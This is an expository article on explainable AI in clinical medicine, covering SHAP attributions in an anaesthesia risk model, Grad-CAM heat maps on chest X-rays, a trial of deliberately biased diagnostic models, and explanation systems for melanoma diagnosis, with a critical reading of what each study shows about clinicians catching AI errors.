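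The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that obeys four rules. The shares must add up to the whole, two features that always have the same effect must get the same share, and a feature that never changes the prediction must get nothing. If two models are added together, each feature's share in the combined model must be the sum of its shares in the two. These rules make the division consistent, but they have nothing to do with whether the prediction is right.

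### From the formula to the chart

The number of groups doubles with every added feature. Three features form 8 groups and 25 form more than 33 million, so computing the full sum is impractical for a realistic model. In 2017, Lundberg and Su-In Lee, the senior researcher on Prescience, published a general method for estimating the sum, called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their review of prediction models in anaesthesia, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) call SHAP the dominant explanation method in that field.

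Prescience shortens the calculation. It treats all the features derived from one monitor reading, such as its averages over different periods, as a single feature. It then evaluates only the groups with the largest weights in the formula, where almost none or almost all of the features are known, and stops when the estimate is steady enough. The model cannot run with blanks in its input, so Prescience fills each unknown feature with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. To save time, it takes these values from 20 typical records that summarise the whole data set. A server could produce an explanation in under five seconds.

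The program also divides up the log odds instead of the probability, so the contributions on the chart multiply. In one published example, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the usual odds. High BMI multiplied them by 1.9, low tidal volume by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75, and everything else by 1.2 (1.9 × 1.4 × 0.75 × 1.2 ≈ 2.4). Purple bars show features that raise the risk, green bars show those that lower it, and the chart labels the largest ones. An anaesthetist needs to remember that these figures are relative. If the usual risk were 1 percent, this patient's would be about 2.4 percent.

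A second chart stacks these bars over time to show what changed when the predicted risk jumped. In one recorded operation, a sudden rise in risk came almost entirely from a drop in tidal volume, and the patient's blood oxygen did fall soon afterwards.

Lundberg and colleagues checked the explanations by replacing one feature at a time with values from other cases and measuring how much the output changed. The results closely matched the SHAP scores for two features they plotted, carbon dioxide in the breath and the oxygen setting. This is some evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, though SHAP and this check both rely on substituting other patients' values.

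### Why the same prediction can have several explanations

A SHAP score depends on choices that a clinician cannot see on the chart. The four rows below show how much these choices matter for the invented model. The patient and the 18 percent risk are the same in every row.

| Method | High BMI | Low tidal volume | Low oxygen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline of 4% | +7 | +5 | +2 |
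| Shapley values, baseline patient has a high BMI | 0 | +8 | +2 |
| Remove one feature from the full record | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The second row shows what a clinic for severe obesity might see if it used its own patients as the baseline. The baseline risk is then 8 percent, and BMI disappears from the chart because this patient's BMI is typical there. Both rows are valid explanations of why the patient's risk differs from a baseline, whether that is surgical patients in general or others at the clinic. But an anaesthetist who doesn't know which baseline the software uses could easily conclude that BMI is irrelevant.

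The last two rows use simpler attribution methods. Removing features one at a time counts the interaction between BMI and tidal volume twice, so the scores add up to 20 points instead of 14. Adding features one at a time ignores the interaction, so tidal volume looks no more important than the oxygen setting.

Correlated features cause further problems. Prescience received a heart rate from the heart monitor and a pulse rate from the oxygen sensor, which are normally almost identical. A model that uses only the pulse rate and one that uses the average of the two would make practically the same predictions, but the first would produce one long bar and the second two shorter ones. Filling in unknown features can also create unrealistic patients. If the program replaces a pulse of 130 with 70 but leaves the heart rate at 130, it runs the model on a combination that hardly ever occurred in the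 training data, and the output may mean very little.

The ranking can also change with the sample of patients. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that SHAP rankings from its small, single-centre sample may be sensitive to which patients were included, and describes them as specific to the model.

Clinicians seem fairly relaxed about such disagreements. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They saw a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, along with the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method left that sign out of its top three. Most participants did not mind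 as long as the alert was accurate, since they would examine the patient anyway.

That is a sensible way to treat a correct alert, and every alert in the interviews was correct. But a clinician on the ward doesn't know whether an alert is accurate, and is supposed to use the explanation to help judge. If two methods produce different explanations for the same alert, a doctor might reject the alert after seeing one and accept it after seeing the other.

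### A high score is not a treatment target

SHAP attributes a prediction to features that need not cause the outcome. In Prescience, low oxygen settings were associated with a higher risk of hypoxaemia, as expected, but so were high settings. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that confounding could explain the association with high settings. Anaesthetists probably give more oxygen to patients they are already worried about. Someone who read this attribution as treatment advice would turn the oxygen down for those patients.

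Low carbon dioxide in the breath also raised the predicted risk. The cause might be existing lung disease or a ventilator moving too much air. The explanation would show the same bar in both cases, although only the second would call for a change in the ventilator's settings. In predictions made before surgery, one of the strongest features was which of the two hospitals the patient was in, because one was a major trauma centre.

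The predictions are also harder to interpret because anaesthetists constantly act to keep oxygen up. A low predicted risk may mean only that the usual care works, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Lundberg and colleagues could not find and remove every such intervention from the records. They argue instead that the explanations let anaesthetists recognise when a prediction rests on their own actions. This is a reasonable hope, but they did not examine it in their test with five anaesthetists.

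Even researchers who know these limits can slip into causal language. Lundberg and colleagues report that drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for 20 percent of Prescience's risk prediction, and infer that many episodes may be preventable. The 20 percent describes how the model makes its predictions. Measuring how many episodes are preventable would take a trial in which anaesthetists changed those drugs and settings and researchers counted the episodes that followed.

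### Acceptance and correct decisions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) included a prediction-only condition, which the Prescience test lacked. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions on six vignettes before and after seeing the software's advice, which came in one of three forms: the result only, the result with a SHAP chart, or a version that included a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it included a clinical explanation. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable.

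The finding is useful to developers whose systems give good advice that clinicians do not use. But acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability do not measure whether the decisions were right, because clinicians may also accept wrong advice more readily.

An explanation does not always change clinicians' attitudes, either. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared a model's output with and without an explanation, and found no significant change in clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. Most responded positively to the output alone, and less expert clinicians found it more helpful.

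Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, come closer to testing explanations on wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real cases of patients with COVID-19 whom a model had assigned to hospital or to care at home. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on the first five and wrong on the last five, and the clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong. Every case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a diagram of a Bayesian network, which is a readable model that links features by probabilities.

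Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72 percent of their answers. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44 percent and the decision tree in 36 percent. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

The ten clinicians agreed with the model on 86 percent of all cases. Bergomi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the wrong predictions, but it must be at least 72 percent. The clinicians made 100 judgements, 50 of them on wrong predictions, and agreed 86 times, so even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they also agreed with 36 of the 50 wrong ones. More experienced clinicians tended to agree more often, and the two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed 90 percent of the time.

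Three explanations per case, including the one clinicians liked best, were not enough to make them reject most of the model's errors. However, the study does not show that the explanations caused this over-reliance. No group judged the cases without explanations, and the clinicians stated their agreement only after seeing all three, so the result cannot be attributed to SHAP. The model's answers were also counted as wrong when they differed from what the hospital had actually done during the pandemic, and the interviews suggested that many of these were borderline cases where the model's answer may have been defensible.

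Bergomi and colleagues also report that the SHAP explanations matched the model's output in all 50 cases they used. SHAP scores are built to add up to the output, so they will match it even when the prediction is wrong.

### What clinicians value in an explanation

Two studies from 2026 confirm that clinicians like feature scores. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists, 12 of whom were cardiologists. The specialists looked at a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure, with the same prediction explained by a SHAP chart, counterfactuals and a short if-then rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the coloured bars, which were quick to read, and asked for normal ranges and trends over time.

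Seven of them were confused at some point by the SHAP chart's values or labels, though a brief explanation usually cleared this up. Ten said that the chart agreed with their clinical judgement. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, was at the top, where a cardiologist would expect it. As with the ventilator model's oxygen level, that does not show that the model gave it the right weight. One cardiologist said of the chart, "I'd factor this into medication dosing", which takes the scores as a guide to what needs treating. The participants were warier of the counterfactuals. One pointed out that a lower predicted risk at a higher haemoglobin level might prompt someone to give an inappropriate blood transfusion.

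In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians compared the same three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. The feature scores came from Integrated Gradients, a different attribution method from SHAP. Participants rated how much each explanation had increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating was 0.54 for feature scores, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Feature scores also had the largest effect on which features participants considered important. Nearly half wanted to see more than one kind of explanation, and 30 of the 39 preferred a short list of the top features to a complete one.

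All five cases were synthetic patients whom the model had rated high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk. The model had therefore made no errors for participants to catch, and more trust was appropriate. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect the groups differed because nurses more often follow set protocols and so have less use for the reasons behind an alert.

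Explanations may also become less valuable as clinicians get used to a system. The intensive care staff Rahman interviewed thought explanations mattered most for new tools, complicated patients and junior colleagues. Once a tool had proved reliable, they expected to rely on its record and their own judgement. These were opinions, and Rahman did not follow anyone over time. If the staff are right, clinicians will pay less attention to explanations after a long run of accurate alerts, and may therefore be paying less attention when a wrong alert arrives.

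## Heat maps on chest X-rays and the detection of biased models

A SHAP chart ranks named measurements that a doctor can compare with what they know about the patient, whereas a heat map only marks places on an image. Heat maps helped the auditors of the COVID-19 classifiers find shortcuts across many X-rays, but a doctor on the ward would have to notice the same kind of fault in a single image.

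### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most networks that classify X-rays are convolutional. They pass the image through many layers of small filters that each respond to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a patch of texture. A filter's output, called a channel, is a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. In one common design, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer outputs about a thousand channels of 7 by 7 numbers. The network then combines the channels into a score for each finding, such as pneumonia.

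Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works backwards from one of these scores. For every number in every channel, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly. It then averages the gradients within each channel to give the channel a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the finding, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of channel k, and Z is the count of numbers in the grid, which is 49 in this design. A pattern with a positive weight generally raises the score, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together place by place, and replaces negative totals with zero:

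H(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the software enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour, usually with red for the highest values.

The table works through an invented network with three channels and a grid of only four places. The score is for pneumonia.

| | Weight | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
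| Hazy texture | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Bone edges | +0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear lung | −0.4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.8 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| **Heat map** | | **0** | **0.1** | **0** | **2.2** |

The lower right quarter would appear red and the rest of the image would have almost no colour.

### What the colours leave out

The channels of a real network are not labeled, so a doctor who sees a red patch in the lower right of the image has to guess which pattern caused it. It could be the haze of an infection, a rib, a fold of skin or a piece of equipment. The map shows where the evidence was but not what it was, which is the problem Rudin illustrated with the husky and the flute.

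A heat map can look right even when the model is using a shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some models for detecting pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model would do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. But a drain lies in the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so a red patch there would look reasonable whether the model was detecting the air or the drain.

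Grad-CAM also hides evidence against the finding, because it replaces negative totals with zero. In the invented example, clear lung lowered the pneumonia score in three of the four quarters, but the map doesn't show this. The colours usually don't reflect the size of the score either. Most software scales each map's colours to make its highest value red, so a map for a 10 percent probability can look as vivid as one for 90 percent.

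The maps are also coarser than they appear, because their smooth edges come from enlarging a small grid. If a 7 by 7 grid covers an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each square is 5 centimetres across.

Averaging the gradients can put colour in the wrong place. Suppose the hazy texture channel had gradients of 2, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 0.5 everywhere. The average would still be 0.5, so the map would still be red in the lower right, even though a slight change in the haze there would not affect the score. This does not happen in networks that average each channel just before a simple final step, because each channel's gradients are then the same across the whole grid.

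### Tests of faithfulness and location

Durak and colleagues point out that a heat map can be plausible, highlighting what a radiologist would expect, without being faithful to the model. They worry most about maps that are plausible but unfaithful, because nobody can identify them by looking.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and generated new heat maps along the way. A faithful map should change beyond recognition, because the randomized network retains nothing it learned. Several widely used methods kept producing similar maps, which Durak and colleagues take as a sign that the maps mostly traced edges and textures in the image. Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed. Passing rules out a gross failure, but a map can depend on the learned parameters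 and still misrepresent how the network used them.

Another test removes the highlighted regions from the image and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Researchers seldom run such checks. Durak and colleagues cite a review of radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, in which 179 deep learning studies included explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

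In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested whether heat maps correctly locate disease on chest X-rays. They compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

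Later results vary widely. One measure, the pointing game, is the share of heat maps whose hottest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. In a study of mammograms cited by Durak and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 and two variants scored 0.30 and 0.35. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images. Three radiologists read those images first without the heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. Because the heat maps always came second, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images twice.

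A heat map may get a poor location score because it misrepresents a sound model, or because it accurately shows that the model uses something other than the disease. An auditor would want to see the second kind of map despite its poor score.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice a heat map that revealed a biased model. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from faulty models, but nobody had established that they worked. The trial recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023.

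Each clinician received nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians made three assessments per patient, judging how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with an AI model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

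Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Unlike the test of Prescience, this design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

The researchers built one of the biased models by training a network to estimate age from an X-ray and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia regardless of the state of their lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density reveals age. One of the researchers told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that a second model predicted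 heart failure in overweight patients and that its heat map highlighted body fat. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, also lists a model biased on COPD.

The researchers intended these faults to be obvious. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

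| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models did considerable harm with or without heat maps. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. In one example, the patient had no pneumonia and the heat map highlighted only bone, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia.

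The trial does not show why clinicians failed to correct the model's errors despite the heat maps. They may have ignored the maps, or looked at them without understanding what the colours meant. Jabbour pointed to the second possibility, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians may also have understood the maps but found a reason to accept what the model was focusing on. Old age makes pneumonia more likely and obesity makes heart failure more likely, so a doctor could decide that the model had found something relevant. But the vignette already gave them the patient's history, and a prediction based only on age or weight adds no evidence about the lungs or heart.

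The participants were not radiologists, who might have recognized more quickly that a pneumonia model should not be using the collarbones. They were younger than average for their professions and were filling in an online survey with no patient at risk. The same Michigan group has also studied letting the AI abstain on some cases.

### How much benefit the trial leaves open

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heat maps did not mitigate the harm from biased models, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (the figures in the table differ by 2.2 because of rounding), with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The results are therefore compatible with heat maps slightly reducing accuracy, and also with heat maps recovering 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased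 model, or nearly two-thirds.

A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance if the trial is too small. The width of this interval implies that a trial would need roughly nine times as many clinicians, or more than 4,000, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true benefit of 2.3 points.

In the trial, heat maps fell well short of making the biased models safe. Even with heat maps, clinicians were between 4.9 and 13.2 points less accurate than with no AI. A modest benefit would be worth having if heat maps had no drawbacks, but a hospital could not rely on it to protect patients from such a biased model.

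The heat maps also had a small effect with the standard model, raising accuracy by 1.5 points. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that this could easily be chance. I see no sign in these figures that the heat maps merely made clinicians follow whatever the AI recommended. If they had, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further when heat maps were added, but the best estimate is that it rose slightly.

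Without heat maps, clinicians gain 2.9 points from the AI on ordinary cases and lose 11.3 on biased ones, so they would do better without it if more than about 20 percent of cases were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With heat maps, the threshold is about 33 percent (4.4 ÷ 13.5). Both are rough estimates, and the difference between them depends on the two small effects that the trial could not establish. To use either figure, a hospital would need to know how many of its own cases were affected, which it could learn from an audit but not from one patient's heat map.

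In the earlier formula, r and w separate right advice from wrong advice. These accuracy figures do not, because a standard model makes some mistakes and a biased one is sometimes right, as when an 82-year-old does have pneumonia.

### Boxes and prototype images

A team led from Johns Hopkins University separated correct advice from incorrect advice in an experiment with 220 US physicians between April and September 2022. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was correct for six X-rays and incorrect for two, an accuracy of 75 percent.

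About half of the physicians saw a box on the X-ray marking the region that the advice was based on. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers call the second kind a global explanation, but it is also an example-based explanation of the case at hand. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so the experiment tested the effect of good explanations on readers, without the errors that a method like Grad-CAM can introduce.

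The physicians opened each X-ray before the advice appeared, but did not have to record a diagnosis. They could then accept, edit or reject the AI's report. The table uses the formula A = p·r + (1 − p)·w with p = 0.75. The last two columns give the number of cases per 100.

| | Correct when the AI is right (r) | Correct when the AI is wrong (w) | Correct overall (A) | AI errors corrected | Right answers changed to wrong |
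|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% | 75.5% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Prototype images | 85.3% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 6.5 | 11.0 |

Physicians shown boxes did 5 points better overall than those shown prototype images, and all of that advantage came from cases where the AI was right. The physicians shown boxes did about as well as the AI alone, because they introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. Those shown prototype images did worse than the AI alone.

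When the AI's advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. Only 10 of 48 physicians gave the right diagnosis when the AI described an X-ray with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) as normal. The 2.5-point difference in w between the two groups is too small to show which explanation is worse. Only 429 of the 1,735 diagnoses involved wrong advice, so the margin of error for the difference is at least 8 points in either direction.

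No group saw the advice without an explanation. The experiment can therefore show that boxes and prototype images have different effects, but not whether either is better than no explanation. It also cannot show how many of the mistakes the AI caused, since some of the X-rays may have been hard to read even without its advice.

The researchers also measured reliance without verification, which they call simple trust, from how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the advice and how quickly the physician reached that diagnosis. Boxes produced more simple trust than prototype images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians shown boxes spent an average of 19.0 seconds on right advice and 19.6 seconds on wrong advice, compared with 22.7 and 23.5 seconds for those shown prototype images. These differences of less than a second between right and wrong advice suggest that neither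 type of explanation prompted physicians to stop and check suspicious recommendations.

Physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when the advice was wrong, and they rated that advice as less useful. The radiologists' ratings fell the most. Like the nurses who accepted recommendations they trusted less, the physicians often did not override the wrong advice despite their doubts.

The AI's stated confidence also mattered, at least when its advice was correct. Non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototype images only when that confidence was high, and radiologists did so only when it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found confident advice with a precise box especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident advice supported only by a prototype image.

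### A heat map in two emergency departments

Both experiments used vignettes, but two emergency departments in Southern California used heat maps in the care of real patients during the first wave of COVID-19. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) describe a system that processed chest X-rays automatically, produced a coloured copy in about four minutes and displayed it beside the original.

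Research assistants working remotely surveyed 45 physicians about 202 X-rays. In 86 percent of the responses, the physicians agreed the tool was easy to use. In 41 responses (20 percent), they said it had contributed to their decisions, most often about the treatment plan (12 responses), further tests (11) or the length of the patient's stay in the department (11). They chose the final diagnosis in only 6 responses.

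*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, cites this deployment as evidence that physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw Grad-CAM heat maps. The original paper doesn't support that description. Six responses credited the tool with influencing the diagnosis, and several physicians reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of it. Some of those tests came back positive. Carlile and colleagues also don't mention Grad-CAM. Their software estimated the probability of pneumonia at each pixel and coloured the image accordingly. The heat map was therefore the prediction itself, and the software gave no separate explanation of how the model had reached it.

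The survey can't establish how much the tool changed decisions, because it had no comparison group, physicians could decline to answer, and they were reporting their own impressions. Carlile and colleagues also did not record whether the AI was right when it influenced a decision. The deployment shows that doctors will use a heat map in a busy department and believe it sometimes affects what they do, but it provides no evidence on whether a heat map helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

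### The “false hope” argument

In 2021, before any of these experiments on wrong advice, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot give a doctor good reason to trust or reject an individual prediction. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to decide whether the model responded to the infection, the edge of the heart or some texture that no human would notice. People tend to assume that the model's reason was the one they would have given, and so feel reassured.

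Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's worry that users cannot tell when an explanation is wrong. They therefore want hospitals to rely on rigorous testing of the model, on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. They advise against requiring explanations for clinical use, but accept that explanations are useful for developing and auditing models.

One reply is that an explanation can give clinicians reason to doubt a prediction even if it can never confirm one. A heat map that highlights the lung proves little, but clinicians should be suspicious of a pneumonia prediction based on the collarbones. Durak and colleagues take roughly this position. They treat explanations as instruments for oversight, like those in a cockpit, and think a model that focuses on the wrong part of an image should alarm a radiologist however accurate it is overall. The logic is sound, but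 the Michigan trial came close to testing it directly, and accuracy ended up far below the baseline even though the heat maps gave clinicians strong reason for suspicion. Radiologists trained to read heat maps might do better, but supporters of this reply would need to show that.

A second objection is that testing, the proposed alternative, can also miss a shortcut that several hospitals' images share, as the COVID-19 audit showed. A doctor also cannot use a good average result at a hospital to predict which future patients the model will get wrong. These limits are a reason to combine testing with audits, but they don't justify using heat maps for individual decisions, because heat maps don't reliably identify those patients either.

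The word “current” in the title leaves room for better explanations. Durak and colleagues describe a method called testing with concept activation vectors, which is meant to show what the model responded to. Researchers collect images that show a concept doctors use, such as the spiky edge of a lung nodule, and images that do not. They find the direction in the network's internal calculations that separates the two sets, then measure how often moving in that direction raises the score for cancer. The result is a statement such as “spiky edges raise the cancer score in 80 percent of cases”, which a radiologist can compare with medical knowledge. That would be valuable in an audit, but it describes the model's behaviour across many images, so a doctor with one X-ray would still not know whether spiky edges had raised that patient's score.

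## Explanations in the diagnosis of skin disease

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and in its early stages it looks much like a nevus, or ordinary mole. Dermatologists tell the two apart by examining the lesion through a lit magnifier called a dermatoscope and checking for criteria such as grey patterns or black dots at its edge. Testing with concept activation vectors can show whether a network responds to such criteria across many images. A team at the German Cancer Research Center built a system that names the criteria present in an individual lesion. It is one of the few systems whose explanations have made specialists more accurate than the AI's advice alone did.

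### Naming the criteria on one lesion

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis, picked the criteria that supported it from a fixed list, and outlined where each one appeared. The researchers then trained a network to predict the criteria rather than the diagnosis. The software calls a lesion a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma criteria. During training, the network tried to minimise

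error in naming the criteria + 10 × mismatch between its heat map and the dermatologists' outlines

The second term penalises a network for predicting the right criterion from the wrong part of the image. In the finished network, heat map values averaged 36 times higher inside the lesion than outside it, compared with 4 times for an ordinary network. This matters because rulers and surgical pen marks, which networks are known to use as shortcuts, usually lie outside the lesion. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on nevi, was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary network.

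For each lesion, the doctor sees the diagnosis, the criteria in words, a note on how strong the evidence is, and a white outline around the relevant region. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion. The software derives the diagnosis from the listed criteria, so they are its actual basis. The explanation does not show how the network recognises a grey pattern.

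### More agreement, right or wrong

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Each diagnosed the same small set of lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy was 66.2 percent when they worked alone. The table shows what the explanation added to the AI's diagnosis.

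| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all cases | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The gains in confidence and trust are statistically significant, but Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12 and 18 percent, whereas the average scores rose by only about 3.5 percent. The larger figures appear to be averages of the percentage change on each image. This method favours increases, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100 percent and a change from 4 to 2 as only −50 percent. Trust also did not depend on the AI's certainty, averaging 6.95 when the AI had strong evidence for at least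 one criterion and 6.96 when it did not.

With only two possible diagnoses, the clinicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong (*w*) fell from 37.0 to 32.1 percent. This drop could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 1.2. If the AI was right on 81 percent of the study's images, as it was in testing, the clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right (*r*) rose from roughly 80 to 82 percent. These estimates suggest that the clinicians made slightly better decisions on average but caught fewer of the AI's errors.

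This is disappointing, because an explanation that names a visible sign and points to it should be easy to verify. One reason may be that dermatologists disagree about which criteria a lesion shows. The researchers scored the overlap between two lists of criteria as twice the number of shared criteria divided by the combined length of the lists, so identical lists score 1. Pairs of clinicians looking at the same lesion averaged 0.28, and a clinician and the network averaged 0.27. An unexpected criterion from the network therefore gives a dermatologist little reason to suspect an error, because a colleague's list would probably differ from their own just as much.

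### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, again compared AI diagnoses with and without explanations, this time tracking the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent when dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). Explanations improved the scores of 34 dermatologists, lowered those of 20 and left 22 unchanged. The average gain of 2.8 points is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

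Doctors diagnosed the same images twice, first with the plain AI and about three weeks later with explanations added. Nobody used the plain AI twice, so practice or extra care the second time might account for some of the gain. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before, but this doesn't rule out a practice effect, because people can get better at a task without remembering individual images.

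The paper suggests several reasons why this study found a benefit when the earlier one did not. Participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the AI was more accurate, and the display showed only the explanation the AI was most confident in. Chance could also account for the difference, because gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are not far apart for studies of this size.

The AI became more accurate partly because the researchers gave it a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without annotations. Because the network now predicts the diagnosis and the criteria in parallel, it can display criteria that played no part in the diagnosis. Its design therefore no longer guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

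The study also does not show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors, because the paper reports their accuracy only across all images. In the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The AI scored 86.5 percent on a larger set of test images, so agreeing with it more often would probably have raised their accuracy even if they caught no additional errors. The AI scored only 76.9 percent on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data, so agreeing with it more often would help less there.

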